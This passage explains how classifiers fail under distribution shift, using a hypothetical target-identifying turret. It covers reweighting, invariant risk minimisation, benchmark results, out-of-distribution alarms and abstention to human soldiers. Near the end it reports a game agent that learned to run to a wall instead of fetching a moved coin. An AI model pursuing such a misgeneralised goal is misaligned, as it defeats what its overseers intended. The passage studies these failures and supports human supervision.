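Knowing that the valley lies outside the turret's domain doesn't help an army that needs a turret there. Many machine learning researchers would rather change the training so that the classifier works in both places. They have a good argument, because some of the rules that are equally accurate on the outpost's recordings, like the conduct rule, would also do well in the valley. A training method that picked one of those rules would lose no accuracy at the outpost.

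Engineers can try to make a classifier carry over by adapting it to one known new setting, by training it on several settings and keeping only the cues that work in all of them, or by training it on data varied enough to cover most settings.

### Reweighting the outpost's recordings

Suppose the army knows that the turret is going to the valley where half the people come at dusk, compared with one in six at the outpost. This is covariate shift, so the outpost's recordings are merely in the wrong proportions. Engineers can correct the proportions by giving each recording an importance weight

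$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

where p_old(x) and p_new(x) are how common such a picture is at the outpost and in the valley. Training then minimises the weighted average of the errors. This average estimates the error in the valley because p_old cancels. If ℓ(x) is the error on picture x,

$$\sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,\ell(x)=\sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x)\,\ell(x)$$

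A recording made at dusk gets a weight of 1/2 ÷ 1/6 = 3, and one made in full light gets 1/2 ÷ 5/6 = 0.6. Suppose that training has to choose between two rules:

| | Error in full light | Error at dusk | Average at the outpost | Average in the valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 2% | 20% | 5% | 11% |
| Rule B | 5% | 8% | 5.5% | 6.5% |

Plain training, which minimises the unweighted average error, picks rule A. Weighted training picks rule B, which makes slightly more mistakes at the outpost and far fewer in the valley. To set the weights, the engineers need only enough unlabelled pictures from the valley to tell how often people come at dusk.

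The method fails where the old data have no examples. If nobody came to the outpost at dusk, p_old is zero for dusk pictures, and there is no recording to weight. If one person in a thousand came at dusk, the weight is 500. Ten of 10,000 recordings then carry half the total weight, and one wrong label among them moves the estimated error by five percentage points. The square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares, is a common measure of how many unweighted recordings the weighted ones are worth. Here it is about 40.

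With photographs, the overlap can disappear much sooner. Nobody can count how common a particular picture is, so engineers often train a second classifier to tell old pictures from new ones and convert its scores into weights. The network that identified the hospitals in the X-ray study gave scores implying that hardly any X-ray from one hospital could have come from the other, so nearly all the weights would be close to zero.

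Weighting doesn't help with the armed herders either, if the classifier's only input is "rifle" or "no rifle". About 31% of the people in that valley carry rifles, compared with 50% at the outpost, so each recording of an armed person gets a weight of 0.61. After weighting, 95% of the armed people in the recordings are still hostile, while in the valley 3% of armed people are.

Other methods of this kind, known as domain adaptation, train the network to turn pictures into internal features whose distribution is the same in both places. A rule learned from the outpost's features should then also work on the valley's. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that the distributions sometimes shouldn't match, because the features that matter may really be more common in one place. With matched distributions, a rule that flags half the people at the outpost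 will also flag half the people in the valley. If only 1% of 10,000 people in the valley are hostile, at least 4,900 of the 5,000 it flags will be harmless.

### What a second outpost reveals

Often nobody knows where a classifier will be used next. Domain generalisation means training a classifier on data from several settings to try to make it work well in one that supplied no data. Arjovsky and colleagues explain the idea with pictures of cows. In one country, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in another 90% do. A green background is a good sign of a cow in both, but the strength of the link varies, which suggests that it depends on the place. The shape of a cow doesn't vary in this way. Engineers usually shuffle the data from all their sources together before training, which destroys the information about which links vary.

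The same reasoning applies to the turret. Suppose the army records people at a second outpost, where harmless people carry rifles twice as often. At both outposts, half the people are hostile, and 95% of the hostile people carry rifles. Suppose also that conduct is a slightly weaker cue than before, so that 90% of hostile people and 10% of harmless people move from cover to cover.

| | First outpost | Second outpost | Both pooled |
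|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless people who carry rifles | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Chance that a person with a rifle is hostile | 95% | 90% | 93% |
| Accuracy of the rifle rule | 95% | 92.5% | 93.75% |
| Chance that a person moving from cover to cover is hostile | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the conduct rule | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With only the first outpost's recordings, the rifle is the better cue. The second outpost's recordings show that what a rifle means depends on local custom, while what conduct means has so far stayed the same. Training as usual on the pooled recordings ignores this difference and still favors the rifle rule, because that rule is more accurate on average. In the valley with the herders, however, the rifle rule would classify 70% of the people correctly and the conduct rule 90%.

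Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the comparison into a statistical procedure. It tries different sets of cues and keeps those whose predictions work equally well in every setting. They reason that a model built on the causes of an outcome should still work after the surroundings change, so the set of causes should be among those kept. For the turret, "rifle" and "rifle and conduct" both fail the test, and "conduct" passes. Using no cues also passes, because half the people are hostile at both outposts, but it is useless for telling friend from foe. The number of sets doubles with every extra cue, so 20 cues make about a million sets. The procedure also needs a list of cues to start from, and a photograph provides only pixels.

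### One last step for every setting

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to find stable cues in raw data such as pixels. Its objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^{e}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^{e}(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

e stands for a training setting and Rᵉ for the average error there. Φ is the part of the network that turns a picture into features, and w is the last step, which turns the features into a label. Plain training only minimises the sum. The condition also requires the same w to be the best possible last step in each setting separately. If Φ includes whether there is a rifle in the features, the best score for an armed person is 95% at the first outpost and 90% at the second. No single w can give both scores, so Φ has to leave the rifle out.

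This problem is very hard to solve exactly, so the practical version replaces the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^{e}(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^{2}\Big]$$

Φ is now the whole network, and w is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its raw score. The penalty measures how quickly the error in each setting would change if w moved away from 1. A network trained on the pooled recordings gives an armed person a score of about 93%, which is too low for the first outpost and too high for the second. Raising w a little would reduce the error at the first outpost, and lowering it would reduce the error at the second, so both outposts add to the penalty. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

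Group-robust training is a simpler alternative that minimises the highest error across the training settings. On the turret it would keep the rifle rule, because that rule's highest error at either outpost is 7.5%, compared with 10% for the conduct rule. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this method amounts to minimising some weighted average of the errors in the training settings. It therefore limits errors in places whose customs lie between those of the two outposts, but not in a valley where 30% of harmless people are armed.

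In simulations with known causes, IRM usually recovered the true relationships far more accurately than plain training. Arjovsky and colleagues also built a test from handwritten digits coloured red or green. Shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every set. Colour predicts it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets but 10% in the test set. A rule based on colour alone would therefore score 85% in training and 10% on the test set, so colour is a good stand-in for the rifle.

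### How many outposts it takes

Two outposts were enough for the turret because only one cue varied. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that when the features combine linearly, IRM finds the best stable rule if there are more training settings than features that vary between settings. With fewer settings, the rule it finds relies on some of the varying features. If ten cues varied, including rifles, coats, armbands and paths, the army would need eleven outposts. An image classifier may use thousands of such features.

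The result is worse for non-linear models such as neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a network can nearly satisfy IRM's practical objective and look almost ideal on the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained network in a sufficiently different setting. If the unstable cues are reversed there, its accuracy can be close to zero. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* adds that the practical version can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can then do worse than plain training in new settings. These proofs show that such failures can happen, but don't establish how often they do.

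The kind of variation between training settings matters, as well as the number of settings. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested several methods on coloured digits. Adding a training set in which colour was a weaker sign of the same label did little to improve performance on the test set, where the colours were reversed. Adding one that also had reversed colours closed most of the gap in performance. For the turret, training data from one outpost where harmless people usually carry rifles and enemies hide theirs would help more than data from several outposts with slightly different customs.

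Another problem with using IRM for the turret is that its condition concerns the chance that a person is hostile, which depends on the base rate. At a third outpost where only 10% of people are hostile, someone who moves from cover to cover has a 50% chance of being hostile, compared with 90% at the other two. IRM would then reject conduct along with the rifle. Engineers could avoid this by first reweighting the recordings so that half the people at each outpost are hostile, but only if they know that the difference comes from the base rate.

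### Plain training in the tests

Researchers compare these methods mainly on two collections of tests, DomainBed and WILDS. In one DomainBed task, a classifier learns from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then has to label sketches. In another, it has to recognise animals at a new camera site. WILDS, from 2021, includes detecting tumours across five hospitals and detecting toxic comments about different demographic groups.

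In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed to compare nine methods on seven data sets under the same conditions. Plain training, carefully run, performed as well as the best special methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had helped to invent IRM a year earlier, so they had no reason to play down its results. They also argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose among the models it produces. For instance, someone has to set λ. Choosing the value that scores best in the training settings can favour local cues, and choosing the value that scores best in the new setting requires labels from that setting.

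In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) later looked directly at causes instead of using the special methods. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, benefits and politics, and sorted the features in each by whether they influence the outcome. In the diabetes task, for example, education and past smoking are causes, while high blood pressure and heart disease are consequences. They then trained about 42,000 models on different sets of features and tested them in other domains, such as other groups of people.

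Models that used every feature were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the training domain and outside it, allowing for statistical error. In seven tasks, the models limited to clear causes did little more than predict the more common label. Adding consequences to the causes improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks whose features included consequences. Almost everything a camera can record about an enemy, including the rifle, is a consequence of hostility, so a turret limited to causes would have very little information to use.

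Nastl and Hardt suggest an explanation. If the domains contain the same kinds of case in different proportions, and each kind keeps its usual label, the best rule for one domain is also the best rule for the others. Leaving features out would not improve a model that already comes close to that rule.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the study didn't test the theory properly. They looked at three of the tasks where the causal models had lost most heavily. Many of the supposed causes there were among the features whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while many other features barely changed. Either the classification was wrong or something unrecorded influenced both the causes and the outcome. They also simulated data from

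$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf b^{\mathsf T}\mathbf r+\text{noise}$$

where x is a cause, **r** is a list of other features, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1 in the test, the model with all the features won. When s changed to −1, the model that used only x won.

If the features are independent of each other, leaving out **r** adds an error proportional to s², and keeping the old coefficients for **r** adds one proportional to (1 − s)². Keeping **r** is therefore better as long as s is above 1/2, so an unstable cue has to lose more than half its strength before a model does better without it. This agrees with simulations by Nastl and Hardt, in which causal features did better only after a strong shift.

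The reply keeps the theory intact but makes it harder to use. If experts can't tell from their knowledge of causes which features are stable, engineers have to find out from labelled data in several domains, and those domains may not include the one where the next change happens.

*When Shifts Happen* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2026) explains the success of plain training by hidden factors that affect both the features and the outcome and vary from place to place. Extra features help because they partly stand in for the hidden factor. On the frontier, the hidden factor might be whether people keep livestock. Sheep don't make a person harmless, but a classifier that takes account of them can learn what a rifle indicates when sheep are present, whereas a search for stable cues might discard both the sheep and the rifle. In one of the paper's experiments, an ordinary network was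 83.7% accurate in the training settings and 80.9% in new ones. Group-robust training reached 82.5% and 79.6%, and IRM 67.7% and 65.5%. IRM lost slightly less accuracy in the new settings, but it was already 16 points less accurate than the ordinary network in the training settings.

### Whether the tests contain the right shifts

The special methods are meant for places where a local cue misleads, so a test must include such a place to show their value. If the turret's makers tested it only at outposts where between 5% and 10% of harmless people carry rifles, the rifle rule would score best every time and they would have no warning about the herders.

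*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most of the popular tests have this fault. In these tests, models that are more accurate in the training setting are usually more accurate in the new one too, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If a local cue misled in the new setting, the models that relied on it most would tend to do better in the training setting and worse in the new one. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with chest X-rays. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs relied on chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so undiagnosed patients don't have them. Testing the model at another hospital wouldn't expose this if most of the patients there had already been treated.

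Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the standard tests for examples on which the usual pattern reverses. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each test and looked for the largest subset of examples on which models that scored better in the setting they were trained for did worse, with a correlation of −0.3 or lower between the two scores.

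| Test | Examples from the new setting | Largest subset with the reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Tumours at the fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Animals at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy in the training setting and accuracy outside it was 0.86 over the whole test and −0.60 over the 55,000. Models with higher overall accuracy were less accurate on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

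An algorithm chose these subsets to make the correlation negative, so the result could have been a coincidence. To check, Salaudeen and colleagues tested each subset on models that weren't used to choose it. Random subsets kept the usual pattern, and the examples misclassified most often showed only a weak correlation. The reversal therefore seems real, but no hospital treats exactly those 55,000 patients, so it doesn't show how a model would do at an actual new site.

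The critics have shown that plain training does well because relying on local cues rarely causes errors in the tests used, but they haven't shown that IRM or its relatives would do better in tests where those cues mislead more often. Nastl and Hardt put the burden of proof on those who recommend causal methods. An engineer who expects an ordinary change of place currently has little reason to prefer a special method. If she expects a cue to reverse, as it might when enemies adopt disguises, the evidence doesn't support relying on either plain training or a special method.

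### Training on pictures from everywhere

If plain training works well wherever new cases resemble the training cases, engineers can try to broaden the training data so that more new cases do. Tabak's wildlife classifier became more accurate on outside collections as it was trained on more studies. CLIP took this approach much further in 2021. It matched a standard ImageNet-trained network on ordinary photographs without using ImageNet's labels, and it lost far less accuracy on sketches and on objects in unusual positions. In 2022 Fang and colleagues traced this robustness mainly to the diversity of CLIP's training images and found that the captions contributed little.

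A model trained on much of the web may have had sketches in its training data, in which case sketches aren't a new setting for it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues investigated this by retraining CLIP on filtered data. When they removed the pictures most similar to the test pictures, most of the robustness remained, so near-copies didn't explain most of it. But when they trained CLIP only on natural photographs, it did much worse on drawings and other artistic renderings, which suggests that much of its apparent ability to handle new styles came from having those styles in its training data.

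More recent work has found the same problem. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that leaked data often compromise tests of models like CLIP, and it proposes harder tests that better represent new conditions. It also warns that if a model trained on web-scale data is strictly required to use features that are the same in every setting, it might forget useful things it had learned. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises a related doubt about the special methods' results, because researchers usually start from a network already trained on another large collection, which may leak information about the supposedly unseen setting.

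Newer test data alone doesn't fix this. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested large models that forecast time series, such as records of demand or traffic, on data from after their training. The models were strong in some fields and unnecessary in others. The largest advantage was in the field that had supplied most of one model's training data, and only that model's family had that advantage. Forecasting differs from labelling pictures, but in both cases testers have to hold back whole domains, which they can do only if developers disclose what is in the training data.

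Even a partial leak of test data into training can greatly inflate measured accuracy. Lekhak and colleagues cite an earlier landmine detector that was 99.3% accurate on a partly withheld test set and 71.5% accurate on a completely withheld one.

Where the web holds plenty of relevant pictures, an army can reasonably not care whether a model generalises or has simply seen everything, as long as it works in the valley. A web-trained model has probably seen rifles, long coats, dusk and sheep, so it should recognise them better than a network trained at one outpost. But captions seldom indicate which side an armed man is on, so the makers still have to use labelled recordings to teach the model who counts as a foe. At that stage the model can again come to rely on a local cue, as CLIP did with brightness when engineers fine-tuned it to recreate the tank story.

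### Labels from the next valley

A few labelled examples from the new setting can make it much easier to choose which cues to use. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the example of predicting skin cancer from two kinds of cause and two kinds of symptom. The new patients have different skin tones, which changes one symptom. The other may have changed too. A doctor can train one model on the causes alone and another on the causes and the symptom that may have changed, then use a few labelled patients from the new group to choose between them.

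For linear models that predict a number, they work out when this succeeds. If there are N candidate models and the best beats each of the others by at least Δ in average squared error, the number of labels needed is of the order of

$$n\approx\frac{\ln N}{\Delta}$$

provided that the old data are plentiful and the inputs haven't changed too much. Halving the gap doubles the number of labels, whereas with ordinary cross-validation it could quadruple it. They also prove that with substantially fewer labels no method can reliably exploit the better candidate. Knowledge of causes is therefore most useful after a large shift, when the candidates differ most and a few labels are enough to separate them.

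The turret has an extra problem because enemies are rare. About 140 labelled passers-by would be enough to choose between the rifle and conduct rules, but the choice would rest almost entirely on false alarms. If 1% of the people are hostile, a sample that size would include one or two enemies on average, with about a one in four chance of including none. It would therefore provide almost no information about how many enemies either rule misses. To collect 100 hostile examples, soldiers would have to find out who some 10,000 passers-by were, while guarding the valley without the turret.

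Importance weighting works without labels from the valley only if the outpost has already supplied labelled examples of everyone who might appear there. IRM needs labelled recordings from places whose customs differ in the same ways as the next valley's. Web-scale training needs examples that connect what the model recognises with who is hostile. The makers could collect all of these for places the army already holds, but a turret built for the whole frontier would also need them from valleys soldiers have not yet entered.

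## Can a system notice unfamiliar inputs and stop?

An army without recordings from the next valley could still use the turret there if the turret passed the people it can't judge to a soldier. Declining to label a case and leaving it to a person or a safe default is called abstention. Suppose a classifier would label 90% of the people in the valley correctly. It makes no mistakes if it hands exactly the other 10% to a soldier, but a thousand per 10,000 people if it labels them too, even though it is equally good at telling friend from foe in both cases. Hospitals rely on the same principle with junior doctors, who can work safely long before they can treat everything, provided they refer the hard cases.

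Plaut builds a research agenda on this idea in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. He attributes many failures of AI systems to domain shift, because developers are unlikely to release a system that misbehaved in training, so misbehaviour in use probably comes from a difference between the two settings. He notes exceptions, such as faults too rare for testers to find.

Plaut thinks better training can't remove the problem, because the world keeps changing and the training data may not determine the right behaviour. He imagines a robot that learns to make coffee on a worktop holding only mugs and ingredients. If somebody later leaves a vase there, the robot can't tell from its training data whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. There are too few people to supervise the robot constantly, and they are often too slow, while a second AI system acting as supervisor could fail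 in the same way. He therefore wants systems to ask for help when they are uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, and to act cautiously until it arrives, so that one person could supervise many of them.

### How the alarms work

Most methods give each input a score and call a person if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. The last layer of a network produces a raw score z for each label, and the softmax formula turns these into probabilities:

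$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The confidence is the largest of the probabilities the classifier assigns to the classes. With a threshold of 90%, the turret would call a soldier about anyone it rated 60% likely to be hostile. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (Techapanurak and Okatani, 2021) also describes a version that runs the network several times with random units switched off and averages the confidence.

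Other alarms use the network's internal features, the list of numbers φ(x) that it computes just before the label. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these lie from the average μ of the nearest class:

$$d^2(x)=\min_c\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Σ describes how the features vary together, so the formula resembles the chemists' leverage. It is applied to the features the network computes from a picture instead of to the picture itself. Engineers can also apply the chemists' nearest-neighbour distances and density estimates to these features.

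Researchers usually report two figures for such an alarm. The first, AUROC, is the same measure as the AUC in the hospital studies. Here it is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more unusual score than a random familiar one. The second, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. "Positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that doesn't set off the alarm. If unfamiliar inputs count as positive instead, the second figure is the false alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar inputs that set off an alarm tuned to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

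Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested confidence-based alarms on 14 image networks. With 95% of familiar pictures passing, the alarms missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 people who approach the turret are of a kind missing from its recordings:

| | Alarm that misses 60% of unfamiliar people | Alarm that catches 95% of them | Alarm that is right half the time |
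|---|---|---|---|
| Share of familiar people flagged | 5% | 5% | 0.19% |
| Unfamiliar people flagged | 8 | 19 | 19 |
| Familiar people flagged | 499 | 499 | 19 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 1.6% | 3.7% | 50% |

Even the detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar people raises 26 false alarms for each genuine one. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar people are. At two minutes per alarm, a soldier would need about 17 hours to check all 518. One soldier can easily do that if the 10,000 people pass in a month, but not if they pass in a day. Plaut's hope that one person can supervise many systems depends on how often the alarms come.

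How well an alarm works also depends on how unfamiliar the inputs are. Techapanurak and Okatani found that alarms on networks pre-trained on a large image collection were nearly perfect at rejecting pictures of an unrelated subject, such as a plate of food shown to a classifier of dog breeds. When the unfamiliar pictures showed five dog breeds held back from training, the confidence alarm's AUROC was 0.89. The better of two Mahalanobis alarms reached only 0.79, though it was among the best with unrelated subjects. The pre-training pictures included some of those five breeds, which probably helped the alarms. In a similar test with dishes of food, the researchers removed the known overlaps with the pre-training pictures, and no alarm exceeded 0.86.

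### Classifiers built to disagree

Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues at Aligned AI, which recreated the tank detector, want the system to work out what its labels could mean. The company's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation* uses photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word HAPPY and every unsmiling one has SAD, so the labels fit both a classifier of expressions and a classifier of text. A smiling face marked SAD has no correct label until someone says which classifier they want. The algorithm should therefore produce both classifiers and ask a person about such a picture. The answer also shows how to label the other pictures.

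*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) explains how to train such classifiers. In the simplest case, two classifiers learn from the same labelled pictures and also receive unlabelled pictures from the new setting. The algorithm repeatedly finds the unlabelled pictures on which the two classifiers disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently about those. It doesn't train them to disagree about the rest, because two sensible readings of the labels will agree about many pictures. The engineer sets the minimum share of pictures on which the classifiers should disagree.

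For the turret, one classifier might flag people with rifles and the other might flag people who move from cover to cover. In the valley, they would disagree about an armed man strolling behind his sheep. If a soldier identifies him as a herder, that is strong evidence against the rifle rule. It took about 140 labels to choose between these two rules when passers-by were picked at random. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, which also trains classifiers to differ, uses labels only for the inputs where they differ most, and in some of its experiments one label was enough. In tests where a spurious cue matched the training labels perfectly, its method did better with four labels from the new setting than two ordinary retraining methods did with 128.

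These methods work well only if the engineer's assumptions about the new pictures are roughly right. Daniels and colleagues tested theirs on six data sets. With the minimum set at 10%, it outperformed the other methods when the cues conflicted in 10% of the pictures. With the minimum at 50%, it did best when the cues conflicted in at least half of the pictures, but poorly when they conflicted in fewer. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that earlier methods of this kind were highly sensitive to the unlabelled pictures, and that training more classifiers didn't help. The network and its pre-training matter too, and the same study found that the second-best choice of learning algorithm could lower accuracy by 20 percentage points.

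The army would need pictures from the valley, but it could collect them with an unarmed camera. A greater weakness is that the classifiers may agree on a wrong answer. If an enemy leaves his rifle behind and walks in the open, both classifiers will label him harmless, and the system won't refer the case to a person.

### Confidence far from the data

An alarm triggered by low confidence is useful only if confidence falls as inputs get stranger. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that confidence usually rises instead in ReLU networks, a common type built from units that turn negative values into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. When an input moves far enough from the training data in any one direction, the network reduces to a single linear formula. The gap between the raw scores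 of two labels then almost always keeps growing as the input moves farther, and softmax turns a large gap into near certainty.

Suppose the turret's score depends on the length ℓ, in metres, of the straight dark object a person is carrying, and nobody in the recordings carried anything longer than a metre:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{foe})}{P(\text{harmless})}=6\left(\ell-\tfrac12\right)$$

A one-metre rifle gives a value of 3, or odds of about 20 to 1, which is close to the usual 95%. A farmer with a four-metre pole gives a value of 21, or odds of more than a billion to one, though the recordings contain no poles.

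Pixel values are bounded, so confidence can't rise without limit for images, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, but it can still pass any threshold an engineer is likely to set. Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks to have low confidence far from the training data, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability provably dominates far from that data. These methods can help with the pole, but their guarantees don't cover unfamiliar people who look much like the ones in the recordings.

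### What the proofs rule out

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, approaches the best available detector as the number of examples grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. No algorithm can do this if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap.

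An extreme case shows why. Suppose a share α of the people who come are unfamiliar but look exactly like the familiar ones, whom the turret always labels correctly. An alarm that never sounds is wrong about a share α of the people, and one that always sounds is wrong about 1 − α. The better choice depends on α, but the outpost's recordings contain only familiar people and so provide no information about it. Fang and colleagues show that learning requires

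$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where R^in and R^out are the error rates of a rule h on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, R^α is their weighted average, and "inf" means the lowest value any available rule can reach. In the example, the right side is zero, because silence is perfect for familiar people and constant alarm is perfect for unfamiliar ones. The left side is the smaller of α and 1 − α, because one rule has to serve both groups.

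Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar pictures don't overlap. But Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which it is learnable, for instance when the unfamiliar pictures clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. Their 2024 paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends the results to alarms judged by AUC. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. An army could still build a good alarm for fog, but it couldn't get a guarantee that the alarm would catch every other kind of unfamiliar input.

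### Unlike the data or unlike the task

Li and colleagues object that the usual alarms don't measure whether an input came from a different source. Confidence measures how strongly the network favours one of its labels, and distance measures how unusual its internal features are. A network learning to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to learn what distinguishes both from an aeroplane, so it may label an aeroplane as a cat with high confidence. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis alarm, which uses distance, had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. Confidence was also often low for photographs from the network's usual source that showed several kinds of object, because more than one label was right.

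Li and colleagues also tested several remedies. Adding a label for "anything else" worked only for things that resembled the examples given for that label. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to be unsure about outliers reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures, which it should have labelled correctly. Larger models trained on more data did better, but even the largest had more than 5% of what the paper calls irreducible error. That term is too strong, because the researchers estimated the limit with a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might have separated more of the pictures. Existing detection methods performed much worse than even the linear classifier.

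An alarm that did recognise every unfamiliar input would still stop the turret in many cases it could handle. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, distinguish data unlike the training data ("out-of-distribution") from data on which the classifier can't do its job ("out-of-task"). The researchers, most of them at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained networks to identify ten types of target in simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise. They set a nearest-neighbour alarm to flag about 1% of images like those in training, and examined four of the networks closely:

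| Test images | Share flagged as unfamiliar | Share labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a higher angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The alarm was a poor guide to which collections of images a network could handle. It flagged the clean simulated images far more often than the real ones from similar angles, but the networks labelled the clean images more accurately. One network would have handed over 1,238 of the 1,345 clean images, although it labelled 92% of those correctly. On the images from the higher angle, the network with the most alarms was the most accurate, though there were only 114 of these images. The alarm was still of some use among the real images from similar angles, where all four networks were between 10 and 24 percentage points less accurate on the flagged images.

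The armed herder causes the opposite problem. If the network has learned to rely on rifles, its internal features for him lie well within the range of those for armed people at the outpost, and it gives him the usual 95%, so neither kind of alarm sounds. The network may have discarded information about his unfamiliar sheep, because sheep did not help it label people at the outpost. An alarm that did respond to sheep would also sound for unarmed herders, whom the turret already labels correctly.

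Plaut and his colleagues tested alarms against the same kind of mistake in a video game. They trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it succeeded about 95% of the time. When they moved the coin, the program ran to the right-hand wall instead of going to the coin. They then let the program hand over to a mentor whenever an alarm sounded. Elaborate alarms, including one that used several networks, did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level. A plain confidence threshold did better, and so did a small random chance of handing over at every step, which in effect means handing over after a long time without success. Plaut points out that this last method works only because running to the wall does no harm in the game. It would not be safe for a turret, which could shoot a herder before handing over.

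### When waiting is dangerous too

The coffee robot can stand still until somebody arrives to deal with the vase. A turret that holds fire and calls a soldier protects the herder, but it may let an attacker through. Plaut accepts that help can be slow, so he wants systems to have a fallback while they wait, such as doing nothing. Hodge and colleagues want engineers to plan the response to each alert before deployment, including what the system does immediately.

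Whether holding fire is the safer choice depends on the place. Let p be the probability that a person is hostile and q the probability that a soldier arrives in time. Let H be the harm done by killing a harmless person and A the harm done by letting an attacker through. Holding fire does an average harm of p(1 − q)A, and firing does (1 − p)H. Firing does less harm only if

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{H}{(1-q)\,A}$$

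If the two harms are equal and a soldier arrives in time nine times out of ten, the odds that the person is hostile must exceed 10 to 1 to justify firing. If no soldier can come, they need only exceed 1 to 1. In the valley with the herders, the odds that an armed man is hostile are about 1 to 31. Even with no soldier nearby, firing would be justified only if letting an attacker through were more than 31 times as harmful as killing a herder. That might be true of a man about to blow up a full barracks, although many people would reject this way of weighing lives.

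The turret can't safely make this calculation itself, because it would use its own estimate of 95% for the armed man, or odds of 19 to 1, and fire in both cases. An alarm only signals that this estimate may be wrong and doesn't provide a better one. Somebody who knows the valley has to choose the default beforehand, based on how many attackers come there, how much damage they could do and how long soldiers need to reach the turret. Plaut would not deploy systems in high-stakes settings unless people can supervise them at least partly, though he expects commercial pressure to lead some developers to deploy them unsupervised. By his standard, a turret at a post that no soldier can reach or watch remotely should stay switched off.

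## Can a system that is told its context judge friend from foe?

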